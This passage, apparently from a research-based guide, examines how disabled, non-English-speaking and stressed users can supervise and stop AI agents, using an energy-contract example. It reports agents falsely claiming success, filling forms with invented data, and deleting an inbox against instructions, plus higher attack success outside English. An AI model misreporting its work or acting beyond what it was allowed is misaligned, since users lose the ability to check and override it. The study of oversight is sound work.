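3. The user goes to the prompt and listens. In browse mode, keys jump between headings, buttons and other items, while in focus mode they go straight to the program. A user in the wrong mode may type a letter instead of jumping to a heading.
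4. The user presses Tab or an arrow key until the right button comes up, then presses it.

The agent can interfere at any point. If it moves the focus without warning, pressing Enter to start a new line in the email may activate "Approve" instead. If it changes the contract silently, the user judges a price that no longer applies. But if it announces everything, the user may miss the prompt among the updates.

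Speech also takes time, and users choose how fast it runs. A 60-word prompt takes 20 seconds at 180 words a minute and 10 seconds at 360. With a 10-second countdown, the slower listener hears only half the prompt, and the faster one hears all of it but has no time left to respond. If both need another 8 seconds to judge the contract and press a button, their time margins are 10 − (20 + 8) = −18 seconds and 10 − (10 + 8) = −8 seconds. A sighted user who spots the fee in 1 second and needs the same 8 seconds has a margin of 1 second.

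Moving the fee into the first 12 words improves the listeners' margins to −2 and 0 seconds, which still leaves no time to hesitate. If the agent goes ahead when the countdown ends, the listeners get the contract. If it cancels, they avoid the contract but can hardly approve anything, so the product is useless to them. A prompt that waits for an answer avoids both outcomes.

### Missed questions and lost focus

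For *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era*, Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) asked 16 programmers who use screen readers to do a task with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, then to use it in their own work for two weeks. Thirteen of the programmers were totally blind and three had low vision.

When Copilot's agent mode needed approval, it announced "Action required: Run command in terminal", but then kept announcing "Progress", so participants couldn't tell that it was waiting for them. One asked, "Do I need to execute the command now? What exactly is the command?" The interviewer, whom another participant called "my accessibility feature", answered such questions to keep the sessions moving, but nobody would have answered them at home.

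Other participants had trouble at later steps. One pressed a shortcut that moved the focus, then typed a message meant for Copilot into an open file. Another heard that a run had succeeded and didn't check the terminal, in a different part of the program, until the interviewer pointed out that it showed an error. Participants spent an average of 11.7 minutes reviewing Copilot's output, almost a third of their working time. An inaccessible display can also make people approve more of an assistant's suggestions. One participant, who used a different assistant, Cline, often accepted its suggestions automatically because reviewing them was so awkward.

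Choosing announcements that suit everyone is hard. One participant liked a continuous sound while Copilot worked, because its end meant that the answer was ready. Others found that progress messages interrupted what they were listening to, and one wanted announcements only when Copilot needed something. Copilot may have improved since, but the same problem arises with any agent that works for several minutes.

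In *“Zooming In” on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies*, Colazzo and Anzillotti (2026) observed one engineer with low vision using Perplexity's Comet browser by voice. Comet filled in a form on a government website with invented data, without asking. During a long delay, the engineer could tell that Comet was still working only because they knew how such systems behave and could just see a coloured animation with their remaining sight. This is a single case, but someone with no sight could not have seen the animation.

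### Following and taking over from an agent

Computer-use agents mostly point and click, which sighted people can follow. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) recorded 8 sighted people and 8 blind or low-vision people doing 60 everyday tasks, such as adding a frying pan to a shopping cart or making a chart. The sighted group completed 99% of tasks and took 92 seconds on average, while the blind and low-vision group completed about 85% and averaged 211 seconds.

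The blind and low-vision participants used no mouse, and 72% of their keystrokes only moved them around the screen. They made 0.85 actions a second on average, so they would need about 24 seconds to reach a stop button 20 key presses away. That is too slow if the energy agent submits its form after 20 seconds. A single shortcut for stopping would remove most of this delay.

The screen reader users also habitually checked their actions before committing to anything. They waited for the screen reader to finish, then repeated the action to confirm that it had worked. An agent that fills in and submits a form in one go gives them no chance to do this. Repeating an instruction to an agent could also cause a new error, such as a duplicate order.

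The researchers gave the tasks to two models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 78.3% with a mouse and keyboard, 41.7% with only a keyboard, and 28.3% when it saw a magnified part of the screen. Qwen3-VL-32B completed 20% with a mouse and keyboard and none in the other two conditions. Newer, stronger models would probably do better. Claude's magnifier figure is doubtful, because 28.3% means 17 successful tasks, but the paper's breakdown by task type describes only two.

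These percentages measure how well agents work under some of the constraints of assistive technology, not how well disabled people supervise them. Even the keyboard-only agent could see the whole screen and did not use the screen reader's speech. A blind user might find it easier to follow and take over from an agent that works by keyboard, but in this test that agent failed more than half the tasks.

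### False reports of success

Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, studied agents on blind people's own computers. They built OLLA, an interface that gives audio feedback after each of the agent's actions, and 8 blind people used it for three weeks. The participants issued 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications. GPT-5 completed 52.5% of them. The researchers later ran the same commands with four other models:

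| Model | Commands completed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 43.9% |
| UI-TARS | 39.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 37.9% |

GPT-5 partly completed another 34%. These cases are particularly hard to supervise by ear, because a user who hears a series of plausible steps has little reason to suspect that one is missing. For example, an agent told to change the font to Arial and the size to 14 sometimes changed only the font. Another chose to save a file as a PDF but never pressed "Save".

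Annotators judged the outcomes, so the success rates don't show how often users noticed a failure. The rates also leave out tasks that people didn't want to hand over. Some participants avoided banking, passwords and personal documents, and one said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Using an agent to buy energy contracts would require the kind of trust that these participants withheld.

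Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, measured false reports of success directly. Four blind or low-vision people used an open-source web agent, TaxyAI, for a week. The agent reported completing 484 tasks but had completed only 189 (39%) correctly. In 182 of the other 295, the user hadn't specified something that mattered, such as a travel date or which of several equally cheap products to buy. Follow-up interviews found that in 95% of such situations, participants hadn't realised there were several valid options. The exact percentage means little with four people, but they clearly often missed choices that the agent made for them.

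The researchers then built Morae, an agent that pauses at these choices. At each step, it generates questions about whether the request is ambiguous and answers them from what is on the screen. If the user needs to decide, it collects the relevant details, pauses, and presents the options in a form that works with a screen reader. For the energy search, it might offer one contract at £165 a month with an exit fee and another at £168 a month without one. The pause would help only if Morae identified the fee as a difference worth mentioning.

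In a technical test on 256 tasks, Morae, running GPT-4o, made 69.8% of the necessary pauses, compared with 59.1% for OpenAI's Operator. But Morae succeeded less often on tasks that needed no pause, at 44.8% compared with Operator's 55.5%.

Ten blind and low-vision people then tried Morae, Operator and TaxyAI. With Morae they completed 5.5 tasks on average, compared with 3.9 with Operator, and made more choices that matched their preferences. They also took longer, 129 seconds compared with 87, which seems reasonable given that they were making the decisions themselves. They rated their awareness of results at 6.4 out of 7 with Morae and 4.6 with Operator, but the study didn't plant failures to test whether they would notice them. Morae still missed about three in ten of the necessary pauses. People who have come to rely on the pauses may assume, when it doesn't pause, that there was nothing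 to decide.

### How blind users check AI output

Blind users are often sceptical of AI output, but they still need a way to check it. In *I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It*, Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues (2026) observed 12 blind people using AI tools of their choice on spreadsheets. Of the 18 errors the researchers observed, 15 were visual, such as a missing chart or the wrong colours. Every participant checked the output, but they missed about half of the visual errors.

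Nine of the 12 participants asked a different AI model to check the work. This helps less than it appears to if the models make the same mistakes. Suppose 10 of 100 charts are wrong. A second model that misses a tenth of the errors would let 1 wrong chart through, but one that shares half of the first model's mistakes would let at least 5 through, and the two models would agree on each of them. Participants also tended to put more trust in tools with more accessible interfaces, even though an accessible interface doesn't make the answers more accurate.

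Other checks take time or another person. Blind people interviewed for *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) described carrying out each AI-generated instruction, listening to the result and going back to check that nothing had broken. A check that takes a sighted person seconds could take them minutes. When a step didn't work, one participant repeated it two or three times, thinking they had missed something. First-time users of agents similarly blamed themselves for Operator's errors. In *Misfitting With AI* (2024), blind people compared apps that describe images or asked sighted people, but the apps sometimes contradicted each other. Knowledge of the subject also helps. It allowed a participant in *More Than Just Access* (2026) to catch a measurement error when the AI's output gave no sign of uncertainty.

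An exit fee in the energy contract should be easier to check than a chart, because it is text. A blind user can open the supplier's terms and search for "exit" or "termination", but they need access to the page that the agent used. Operator showed its users a stream of images from a remote browser, and Peng and colleagues' participants found it hard to verify the outcome because their screen readers couldn't read that browser. Any agent that works on a cloud computer, as Dots do, needs to avoid the same problem.

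### Motor, speech, hearing and cognitive disabilities

All of these studies recruited blind or low-vision people. Peng and colleagues leave adaptations for motor and cognitive disabilities to future work. Predictions about other groups are therefore based mainly on how the controls work, and these predictions have to be tested.

For people with motor disabilities, the main problem is often the time needed to reach the stop control. Someone who uses a single switch may have to wait while the software highlights each control in turn, then press the switch at the right moment. With 12 controls and 1.5 seconds on each, reaching the tenth takes up to 15 seconds, and missing it means waiting another 18. Putting "Stop" first would greatly shorten the initial wait. Someone with a tremor may hit "Approve" when aiming for "Decline". Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues cite a dataset of mouse and touchscreen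 use by more than 700 people of varied ages and motor abilities. It covers low-level tasks such as pointing and dragging, so it could help estimate how long a press takes, but not whether the person would judge the contract in time.

Suppose voice control software recognises a person's "stop" 60% of the time and each attempt takes 4 seconds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of success is 60% after 4 seconds and 1 − 0.4² = 84% after 8. In practice, software that mishears someone once will probably mishear them again, so the second attempt is less likely to work than the first. Hearing "don't approve" as "approve" is a worse error. People who use voice control need another way to stop the agent, and a critical action should require more than one recognised word.

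Deaf users can miss sounds that blind users depend on. Morae plays a distinct tone when it needs an answer, but a deaf person needs the app to vibrate or show a message as well. The message has to stay on the screen because the person may be looking elsewhere when it appears. A deafblind person who reads braille needs it to stay even longer.

Cognitive and learning disabilities can make it harder to read long prompts, remember relevant facts and resume after an interruption. A person with dyslexia who reads 100 words a minute needs 36 seconds for the 60-word prompt. Someone with poor memory may understand the fee but not connect it with the move the family discussed last week. Someone who loses their place after a phone call may press the largest button. If a carer controls the account, it may also be unclear who has the authority to decide.

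*Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) argues that human oversight depends on accessible interfaces in plain language. It also warns that readability scores are often a poor guide to comprehension, particularly for people with cognitive disabilities. The paper proposes a system without testing it on users, but the warning is sensible. "You pay £400 if you leave" gets a good readability score, but a reader may not realise that moving house counts as leaving. To check comprehension, researchers should ask participants what would happen if they moved in six months.

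Asking disabled participants whether they trust the agent is less useful, because people may rely on a tool despite their doubts. Johnson, Lewis and colleagues (2026) held focus groups about generative AI in general with 20 people with different disabilities, and the title of their paper, *I Don’t Trust it, but I Use it*, suggests this pattern.

### Passing the accessibility guidelines

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by W3C, are the usual standard for checking whether disabled people can use a website. Several criteria in version 2.2 apply to approval prompts, but an agent can meet them all and still leave the user unable to override it.

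| Criterion | What it requires | How an override could still fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keyboard | Every function works from a keyboard, with narrow exceptions | "Stop" is 20 key presses away |
| Timing adjustable | Users can turn off, adjust or extend a time limit, with some exceptions | The setting is in a menu the user has never opened |
| Status messages | Assistive technology can announce a message without moving the focus | "Progress" drowns out "Action required" |
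| Error prevention (legal, financial, data) | Users can reverse a submission, correct errors in it, or review it first | The agent clicks through the supplier's review page |

Under the timing criterion, a site that relies on letting users extend a time limit must warn them and give them at least 20 seconds to extend it with a simple action, such as pressing the space bar. They must be able to do this at least ten times. A fixed 10-second countdown would normally fail. But an agent that submits the form 20 seconds after finding the fee, without ever asking the user, arguably sets no time limit, so this more independent agent could pass where the one with a prompt fails.

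WCAG's criterion for error prevention has a similar gap because it is written for a person who uses the page directly. A supplier can provide an excellent page for reviewing the contract, and the agent can read it and press "Confirm" in under a second. The supplier's site meets the criterion, but the customer never sees the page. The agent's own prompt then has to provide the review, and it may show only the price.

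The guidelines are still worth applying before any test with participants. But Kodandaram and colleagues point out that blind people may struggle to find, understand and operate controls that are technically accessible.

### Independence and the means to check

Some disabled people may reasonably prefer an agent that they can't fully check to a website that they can't use. In the follow-up to the *Morae* field study, participants completed 40% of tasks with the agent and 25% with only a screen reader, and took 42 seconds per task instead of 217. *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?* (A11y explained, 2026) describes an experiment with 30 blind and low-vision people in which task success was higher with a conversational browsing system than with a screen reader. One of the blind programmers who used Copilot could now produce interfaces that had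 previously taken great effort, but still asked a sighted colleague to check the result.

A company that withheld agents until everyone could supervise them perfectly would take these benefits away. But if a blind user has to ask a neighbour to check every contract, the agent gives them little independence, and the neighbour learns about their finances.

The benefit of an agent depends on checking, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose ten blind customers could each save £180 a year by changing energy supplier. With only a screen reader, three switch and save £540 in total. With an agent, all ten switch, but two get contracts that leave them each £400 worse off. The group's total gain is 8 × £180 − 2 × £400 = £640. If one of the two catches the problem and stays with the old supplier, the gain rises to £1,040.

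The agent is worthwhile on average even when nobody catches its mistakes, which supports the case for independence. But the average does not help the two customers who lost £400, and a few larger losses would wipe out the gain. Companies should make agents available for routine tasks and reserve the most careful controls for critical actions. They could also offer guidance as an alternative. *From Struggle to Success* (2026) describes a system that guides screen-reader users through computer tasks while they carry out the steps themselves. This is slower than handing the task over, but users know what they have pressed.

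### A test with participants' own assistive technology

The A11y-CUA study shows why participants should use their own devices. Two of its eight blind and low-vision participants tried personal shortcuts that didn't work on the researchers' laptop. A test of the energy agent could run as follows:

1. Record the participant's speech speed, magnification, switch timing or other settings, without changing them. Then time how long they take to find and press a named button in an app that they know well. This helps to distinguish a slow interface from a slow method of input.
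2. Give them the family's details and another task, such as answering email, so that the agent has to get their attention.
3. Run the agent with the £400 exit fee, and with a correct contract whose fee expires before the move. Nobody should relay what is on the screen. If a researcher has to step in to continue the session, they should record a failure at that step.
4. Record the screen reader's speech along with the keystrokes and the position of the focus. If the speech never includes the fee, the problem is in the prompt or the navigation, and comprehension hasn't had a chance to fail.
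5. Let participants check the contract however they like, including with another AI model or a sighted person. Record the time and the help they used, and report separately how many succeeded alone.
6. Test "Stop" in the real product while the assistive technology is running, because both may use the same keyboard shortcut. Then look at the account to see whether the stop worked.
7. After the usual open questions in the debrief, play back the speech and ask where the participant stopped listening and why.

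Researchers can repeat the test with a new failure and one feature changed, such as the countdown or the position of the fee. Suppose screen-reader users stop the contract 30% of the time with a 10-second countdown and 70% of the time without one, while sighted users stop the contract 70% of the time either way. The countdown then explains the whole gap, and the company should remove the countdown before rewriting the prompt.

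## Language, literacy and digital access

Removing a countdown doesn't help someone who can't read the prompt. Suppose the mother in the energy example reads Polish easily but English only with effort. The supplier's contract is in English, and the agent translates for her. Language can then cause trouble at five points:

| Where language matters | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Her instruction | She writes in English because the app is in English, and leaves out a condition she can't phrase |
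| The agent's reading of it | She writes in Polish that the family doesn't want to "tie itself" (*wiązać się*), and the agent looks for separate gas and electricity contracts instead of short ones |
| The supplier's page | The agent finds the price but misses the exit fee in the terms |
| The approval prompt | The agent translates "exit fee" as *opłata za wyjście*, which sounds like a charge for going out |
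| The word that stops it | She types *przestań* ("stop it"), but the app recognises only English commands |

The first three problems make the agent go wrong more often, and the last two make its mistakes harder to stop. These effects multiply. Suppose that in English the agent goes wrong in 10 of 100 tasks and users stop half of those failures, so 5 get through. If in Polish it goes wrong in 15 of 100 and users stop 35% of those, almost 10 get through.

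### How agents perform outside English

Monolingual tests can make an agent look better than it is for many of its users. Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026), in *LoWAgent*, built six websites, including a shop and a railway ticket office, with matching versions in English, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Amharic. These are the shares of text-based tasks that four of their agents failed:

| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu | Amharic |
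| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13.6% | 15.1% | 17.3% | 17.6% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.7% | 21.3% | 22.0% | 24.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.4% | 25.3% | 27.6% | 32.0% | 31.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 35.8% | 46.2% | 50.2% | 50.9% | 69.1% |

Someone supervising GPT-5.6 Luna in Amharic would have about twice as many mistakes to catch as someone supervising it in English. In one Bengali shopping task, an agent found the right product but skipped the price filter and chose an item over the price limit. This error resembles accepting an exit fee the customer had ruled out. All the models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so stronger agents would probably do better in every language.

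Agents' success also depends on which text is in the other language. In *SEATauBench*, Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) tested customer-service agents in Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino. The agents succeeded in 62% of tasks in English and 61% when only the conversation was in another language. Success fell to 55% when the researchers translated only the tool descriptions, and to 51% when they translated the conversation, tools, policies and records. The 55% figure covers only two of the three agents, and the simulated customers also made more serious errors outside English, which may explain some of the decline.

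This is awkward for supervisors because they only see the conversation. For example, an agent could chat in good Thai but still misread a Thai contract.

Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in *MAPS* when they translated users' requests into eleven languages but left the agents' tools and documents mostly in English, as in the mother's case. Success on general assistant tasks fell from 47.4% to 35.8%, while results in mathematics and coding, where much of the request is symbols or code, barely changed. Translating the requests back into English before running the agents raised success only to 42%. The language of the conversation may have had a smaller effect in Nguyen and colleagues' study because the tasks and models were different and the simulated customers could clarify what they wanted over several messages.

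Computer-use agents also have to read the screen. *MPR-GUI* (2025) compared models on matching screens in six languages and found consistent performance gaps between English and the other languages, especially on tasks that needed reasoning.

### Safety in other languages

Agents can also be easier to misuse or attack outside English. In the experiment by Hofman and colleagues, attacks on an agent succeeded 32.7% of the time in English and 47.3% on average in the other languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) gave ten models harmful requests in seven languages. The models started a search tool for 46.9% of the requests in English and 67.4% in other languages. This is evidence about users who want to cause harm, and starting a search doesn't mean the model gave a harmful answer.

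The pattern was less regular in the largest official test. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a network of government AI institutes tested two agents in nine languages. Each agent had 156 tasks per language involving fraud or leaks of private information. The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of them, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. The larger model did better overall in English, but the smaller one did not, and there was no consistent ranking of languages.

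Each agent ran only once, and translation errors broke some of the tools, so differences of a few points mean little. The models are also old. The network published its first results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The agents passed less often than the chat models in the network's earlier *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), although the two exercises used different models and tasks.

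In the agent test, one of the models replied in the user's language in only about half of the Telugu tasks, so a user could get an answer they can't read. The institutes also had language models judge whether the agents had behaved safely. These judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and in most languages they were too lenient. Companies that replace approval prompts with automated checks should test those checks in every language they offer, even though systems such as Meta's Sentinel and Anthropic's auto mode differ from the judges in this test.

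### Unequal answers and confident wording

Two further effects come from studies of chat, so applying them to agents is an inference.

Models may answer some people worse than others, even when everyone asks the same question in English. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 were all less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Accuracy was generally lowest when it described someone who was both. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of the time for these users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography.

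Many of the biographies were invented and some were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. The models also date from 2024. But agents often store facts about their users, and an agent whose records show that a customer struggles with English might leave out the fee when it simplifies a contract. A company can check this without recruiting anyone. It can run the energy search 100 times with "English is my second language" in the customer's profile and 100 times without, then count how many prompts in each set mention the £400.

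Second, people respond differently to the same degree of confidence in different languages. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw hard trivia questions, half of them in English, with only the opening words of a model's answer, such as "I think it's". They chose whether to rely on the model's answer or look it up.

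They relied on confident openings 78.9% of the time in Japanese, 66.3% in English, 61.9% in German and 54.5% in French. The researchers multiplied these rates by how often a model was wrong when it sounded certain. For GPT-4o, the results were

Japanese: 78.9% × 14.9% ≈ 11.7%

English: 66.3% × 11.3% ≈ 7.5%

The study estimates that people would rely on a confident wrong answer about 1.6 times as often in Japanese. This assumes that people are as likely to trust a confident answer when it is wrong as when it is right. The study couldn't check that assumption because nobody saw the full answers.

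Participants also relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedging is so common in Japanese that people take it less as a warning. "I think there is no exit fee", translated into Japanese, may therefore reassure Japanese readers more than the original reassures English readers. "I did not open the terms page" is safer in any language because it gives the user a fact to act on.

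### Why translating the prompt is not enough

Translating a text back into the original language is a common check for translation errors, but *opłata za wyjście* comes back as "exit fee", so this check would not reveal that the Polish phrase is misleading. A Polish speaker who reads the prompt without seeing the English is more likely to notice the problem.

Even a correct translation may leave out what the mother needs to know. "Charge for ending the contract early: £400" is accurate in Polish, but she still has to realise that moving house could end the contract, and then compare the fee with the saving. The new contract saves £15 a month, or £360 over its full 24 months, which is less than the fee. The prompt could therefore include this warning even if nothing is known about her plans: "If you leave early, even because you are moving, this contract will cost you more than your current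 one."

She also can't easily check the prompt against the supplier's terms, which are in English. Showing the original sentence beside the translation would at least let a relative or an advice worker compare them.

The best way to test understanding is to ask people what will happen if they approve. Nurses use a similar method, called teach-back, when they ask patients to explain in their own words how they will take a medicine. For the energy agent, it could work like this:

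1. The participant decides whether to approve the contract, before hearing any of the questions.
2. With the prompt still on the screen, the researcher asks in the participant's best language, "What happens if you press Approve?" and then "What happens if you move in six months?"
3. Two people who speak that language score the answers without knowing which version of the prompt the participant saw. They look for three facts: the contract lasts two years, leaving early costs £400, and moving can count as leaving.

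The answer "We'll pay £165 instead of £180" is true but contains none of the three. "It's £400 if we cancel, but we're only moving" shows that the participant read the fee but missed its consequence. "Yes, I understand" scores nothing, since people often say this out of politeness.

Researchers should compare at least three prompts: the English original, a direct translation and a version that spells out the consequences. If 35% of Polish readers give a full answer with the original, 50% with the translation and 80% with the clearer version, then translation accounts for 15 points of the improvement and clearer content for 30. If the clearer version also helps people who read English well, the company should use it for everyone.

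### Low literacy, dialect and speech

Some people speak the prompt's language fluently but read it slowly or hardly at all. A company can't identify them from their language settings, and many are embarrassed to say they have trouble reading. Someone who relies mainly on numbers and colours may see "£165", "£400" and a green button, and assume that £400 is the saving.

A "read aloud" button can help, as long as the audio includes the fee and the user can replay it. It may not help on a bus or in a room full of relatives. In a test, researchers should give the instructions and questions aloud, because a written questionnaire would drive away the people they most need. But, as with interpreters, they should let the participant deal with the prompt itself without help.

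The results for speakers of African American Vernacular English in *Lost in Simulation* suggest that dialect can affect the conversation even in text. Speech recognition software adds errors of its own, and it tends to make more of them with accents and dialects that were rare in its training recordings. It may turn "fifteen" into "fifty", or "don't renew" into "renew".

An app can misinterpret users who switch between languages. In casual Polish, *no* means "yeah", and the word for "no" is *nie*, pronounced roughly "nyeh". An app set to English could treat a Polish speaker's *no* as a refusal and their *nie* as "yeah". For critical actions, the app should repeat the decision and ask the user to confirm it on the screen.

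Typed commands have similar limits. OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, recognises certain phrases as an order to stop. A February 2026 test version added stop phrases in languages including Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and Russian. Polish isn't in the list of examples. A phrase must be the whole message, apart from punctuation, so "Stop, we're moving in June" wouldn't match.

This rule is sensible because otherwise "don't stop" might halt the agent. But a message that doesn't trigger the shortcut presumably reaches the model as an ordinary interruption. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on long web tasks and found that powerful models still had difficulty handling interruptions effectively and efficiently.

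Researchers can find out which words an agent needs to recognise by asking participants to stop it without telling them how. They should collect everything people type or say in each language, then check how much of it stops the agent. A large stop button with a familiar symbol removes much of the need for the agent to recognise these words.

### Devices, data and helpers

Knowing the right words to stop an agent doesn't help if they don't work from the user's device. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) describes how an OpenClaw agent deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, even though she had told it to ask for confirmation before acting. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026), and she had to run to her computer. A user whose agent runs in the cloud can't physically reach the machine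 it runs on.

Most users know less than Yue, and many have worse equipment. The effects below follow from how phones and networks work, but only a test can show how large they are.

**Small screens.** If a phone with enlarged text shows 25 words at a time and the fee is the 40th word of the prompt, the user has to scroll to see it. An "Approve" button that stays at the bottom of the screen lets them approve the action without seeing the fee.

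Some old phones close background apps to save memory, so a notification may come late. Slow apps also reduce the time margin. If the agent submits the form 20 seconds after the notification, the app takes 12 seconds to open and the user needs 15 seconds to read and respond, the margin is 20 − (12 + 15) = −7 seconds, so the user responds too late to stop the submission.

**Costly data.** A live video of the agent's screen at one megabit per second uses 225 megabytes in half an hour. Watching four half-hour tasks would use most of a one-gigabyte monthly allowance. A text list of the agent's actions would use a tiny fraction of the data that video does. People who turn mobile data off to save money won't get the agent's prompts until they turn it back on.

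**Shared phones and computers.** A son who borrows the phone to play a game may clear the notification before his mother sees it, even if everyone agrees that the account is hers. Hiding the details on the lock screen protects her privacy but also hides the fee. Willison reports that Anthropic's Cowork agent skipped scheduled tasks while the computer was asleep, then ran them automatically when it woke. If a laptop is shared, the next person to open it could start a task they knew nothing about.

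Some people use a phone mainly through a neighbour, a grandchild or a librarian. The helper may read out "£165, that's cheaper" and leave out the fee, because only the customer knows about the move that makes it matter. When researchers test such a pair, they should record what the helper reads aloud and ask how often the helper visits, since a prompt that lasts only a day can expire before a weekly visit.

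### A stop that arrives too late

A dropped connection can defeat a user who does everything right. Suppose the agent runs in the cloud, doesn't wait for approval and submits the form after 20 seconds:

| Time | On the mother's phone | On the agent's cloud computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 seconds | The contract and the fee appear | The agent starts filling in the form |
| 4 seconds | The phone loses its signal, but the screen looks the same | The agent carries on |
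| 9 seconds | She presses "Stop" and sees "Stopping…" | Nothing arrives |
| 20 seconds | The screen still shows "Stopping…" | The agent submits the form |
| 35 seconds | The signal returns and the phone sends the stop | The stop arrives and the agent halts |
| 36 seconds | The screen shows "Stopped" | The supplier has already accepted the contract |

She acted in plenty of time, with a margin of 20 − 9 = 11 seconds measured on her phone, but the margin where the agent runs was 20 − 35 = −15 seconds, which means her stop arrived 15 seconds too late. Tests over unreliable connections therefore also need to record when the system receives the stop.

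The final message makes things worse because it will probably lead her to believe that she prevented the contract. At 9 seconds, the app should have shown "No connection: the agent has not received your stop". At 36 seconds, it should have told her that the contract had gone through and how to cancel it.

A better design would have the agent check every few seconds that the user's phone is still connected, and hold any critical action if it gets no reply. In this example, the agent would notice the lost signal well before 20 seconds and wait, so the late stop would not matter. People with poor connections would face more of these delays, so the agent should continue with harmless work, such as comparing tariffs, while it waits.

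Requiring approval also solves this problem, but if the mother approves the £165 contract while offline and her phone sends the approval an hour later, the price may have changed. An approval should apply only to the exact terms she saw, and it should expire.

Tests should also cover restarts. OpenClaw's *Release notes* for version 2026.9.2 state that eligible interrupted tasks resume after a restart. This is useful after a crash, but someone who switches the computer off to stop the agent does not want the task to resume. Engineers should stop a task, restart the computer and check that the task stays stopped.

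### Which combinations to test first

Language, device and connection can make each other worse. A user who reads slowly has less time to spare for a slow phone, for example. Testing every combination is expensive, so the company should start with the most informative ones. The contract is in English in every cell of this matrix:

| | Recent phone, steady connection | Recent phone, connection drops | Old shared phone, steady connection | Old shared phone, connection drops |
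| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads English easily | First | Second | Second | Later |
| Reads Polish, little English | Second | Later | Later | First |
| Speaks English, reads little | Second | Later | Later | First |

Before testing with participants, engineers should cut the connection at many different moments and fix any fault that causes a stop command to be lost. In the sessions with participants, researchers should cut it at the same point for everyone, so that no one gets a harder test by chance.

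The first three cells cover the best case and the two hardest ones. If participants do badly in the hardest cells, the second group of cells shows why, because each differs from the best case only in its row or only in its column. An old shared phone combines two difficulties, so if participants do badly in that column, researchers should test an old phone and a shared phone separately.

The results also show whether the difficulties compound. Suppose 60% of people stop the contract in the best case, 45% when they read Polish, 54% on an old shared phone and 48% when the connection drops. If each difficulty cut success by the same proportion in combination as it does alone, the rate for all three together would be

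60% × (45 ÷ 60) × (54 ÷ 60) × (48 ÷ 60) ≈ 32%.

If the real rate is close to that, the company can work on each problem separately. If it is only 15%, the problems are probably making each other worse, and the remaining Polish cells will help show which combination is responsible.

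## Stress, time pressure and fatigue

Someone who can easily read a prompt on a good phone may still approve the £400 exit fee because the prompt arrives at a bad moment. The mother in the energy example might be late for work or have been up all night with a baby. A test should separate at least five conditions that people call "stress", because they can change behaviour in different directions.

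Time pressure means having less time than a person would like. Stakes are high when a mistake would cost a lot. Workload here includes the effort of everything the person is doing, not only supervising the agent. Fatigue builds up over hours, and rest relieves it. Acute stress is the body's short-lived reaction to a threat, such as a racing heart and attention fixed on the danger. These are their likely effects on the mother:

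| Condition | Example | Noticing | Judging | Acting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time pressure | The price expires in 30 seconds | She reads the price and skips the rest | She leans on the agent's choice | She answers sooner than she has to |
| High stakes | The family couldn't pay an unexpected £400 | She reads more of the prompt | She takes longer, but may not judge better | She may hesitate until the offer expires |
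| Workload | She is cooking and helping with homework | She looks at the phone late | She forgets about the move | She has little time left |
| Fatigue | She has just finished a night shift | Her attention drifts | She may be too sure of a wrong answer | She approves to get it over with |
| Acute stress | The smoke alarm is going off | She attends only to the alarm | She can't weigh the fee against the saving | She presses the wrong button |

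A quiet laboratory removes most of these conditions, because the participant is rested, has one thing to do and is already looking at the screen. Suppose the agent submits the form after 40 seconds and the mother needs 30 seconds in the laboratory, which leaves her a margin of 10 seconds. If she is cooking at home and takes another 15 seconds to look at her phone, she needs 45 seconds and misses the deadline by 5, even though her skills are the same.

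A calm test can also underestimate people, because they may read a contract less carefully when the money is imaginary.

### Deadlines and money at stake

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. Each specialist judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images after a two-week break with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

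The researchers measured how much weight the specialists gave to the AI's advice:

weight = distance moved from the first estimate ÷ (distance moved + distance still left to the AI's estimate)

A weight of 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its answer. Someone who first said 20%, saw the AI's 40% and settled on 30% moved 10 of the 20 points toward the AI's answer, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large less than 2% of the time). In the same example, that difference would change the final estimate only slightly, from 29.6% to 30.8%.

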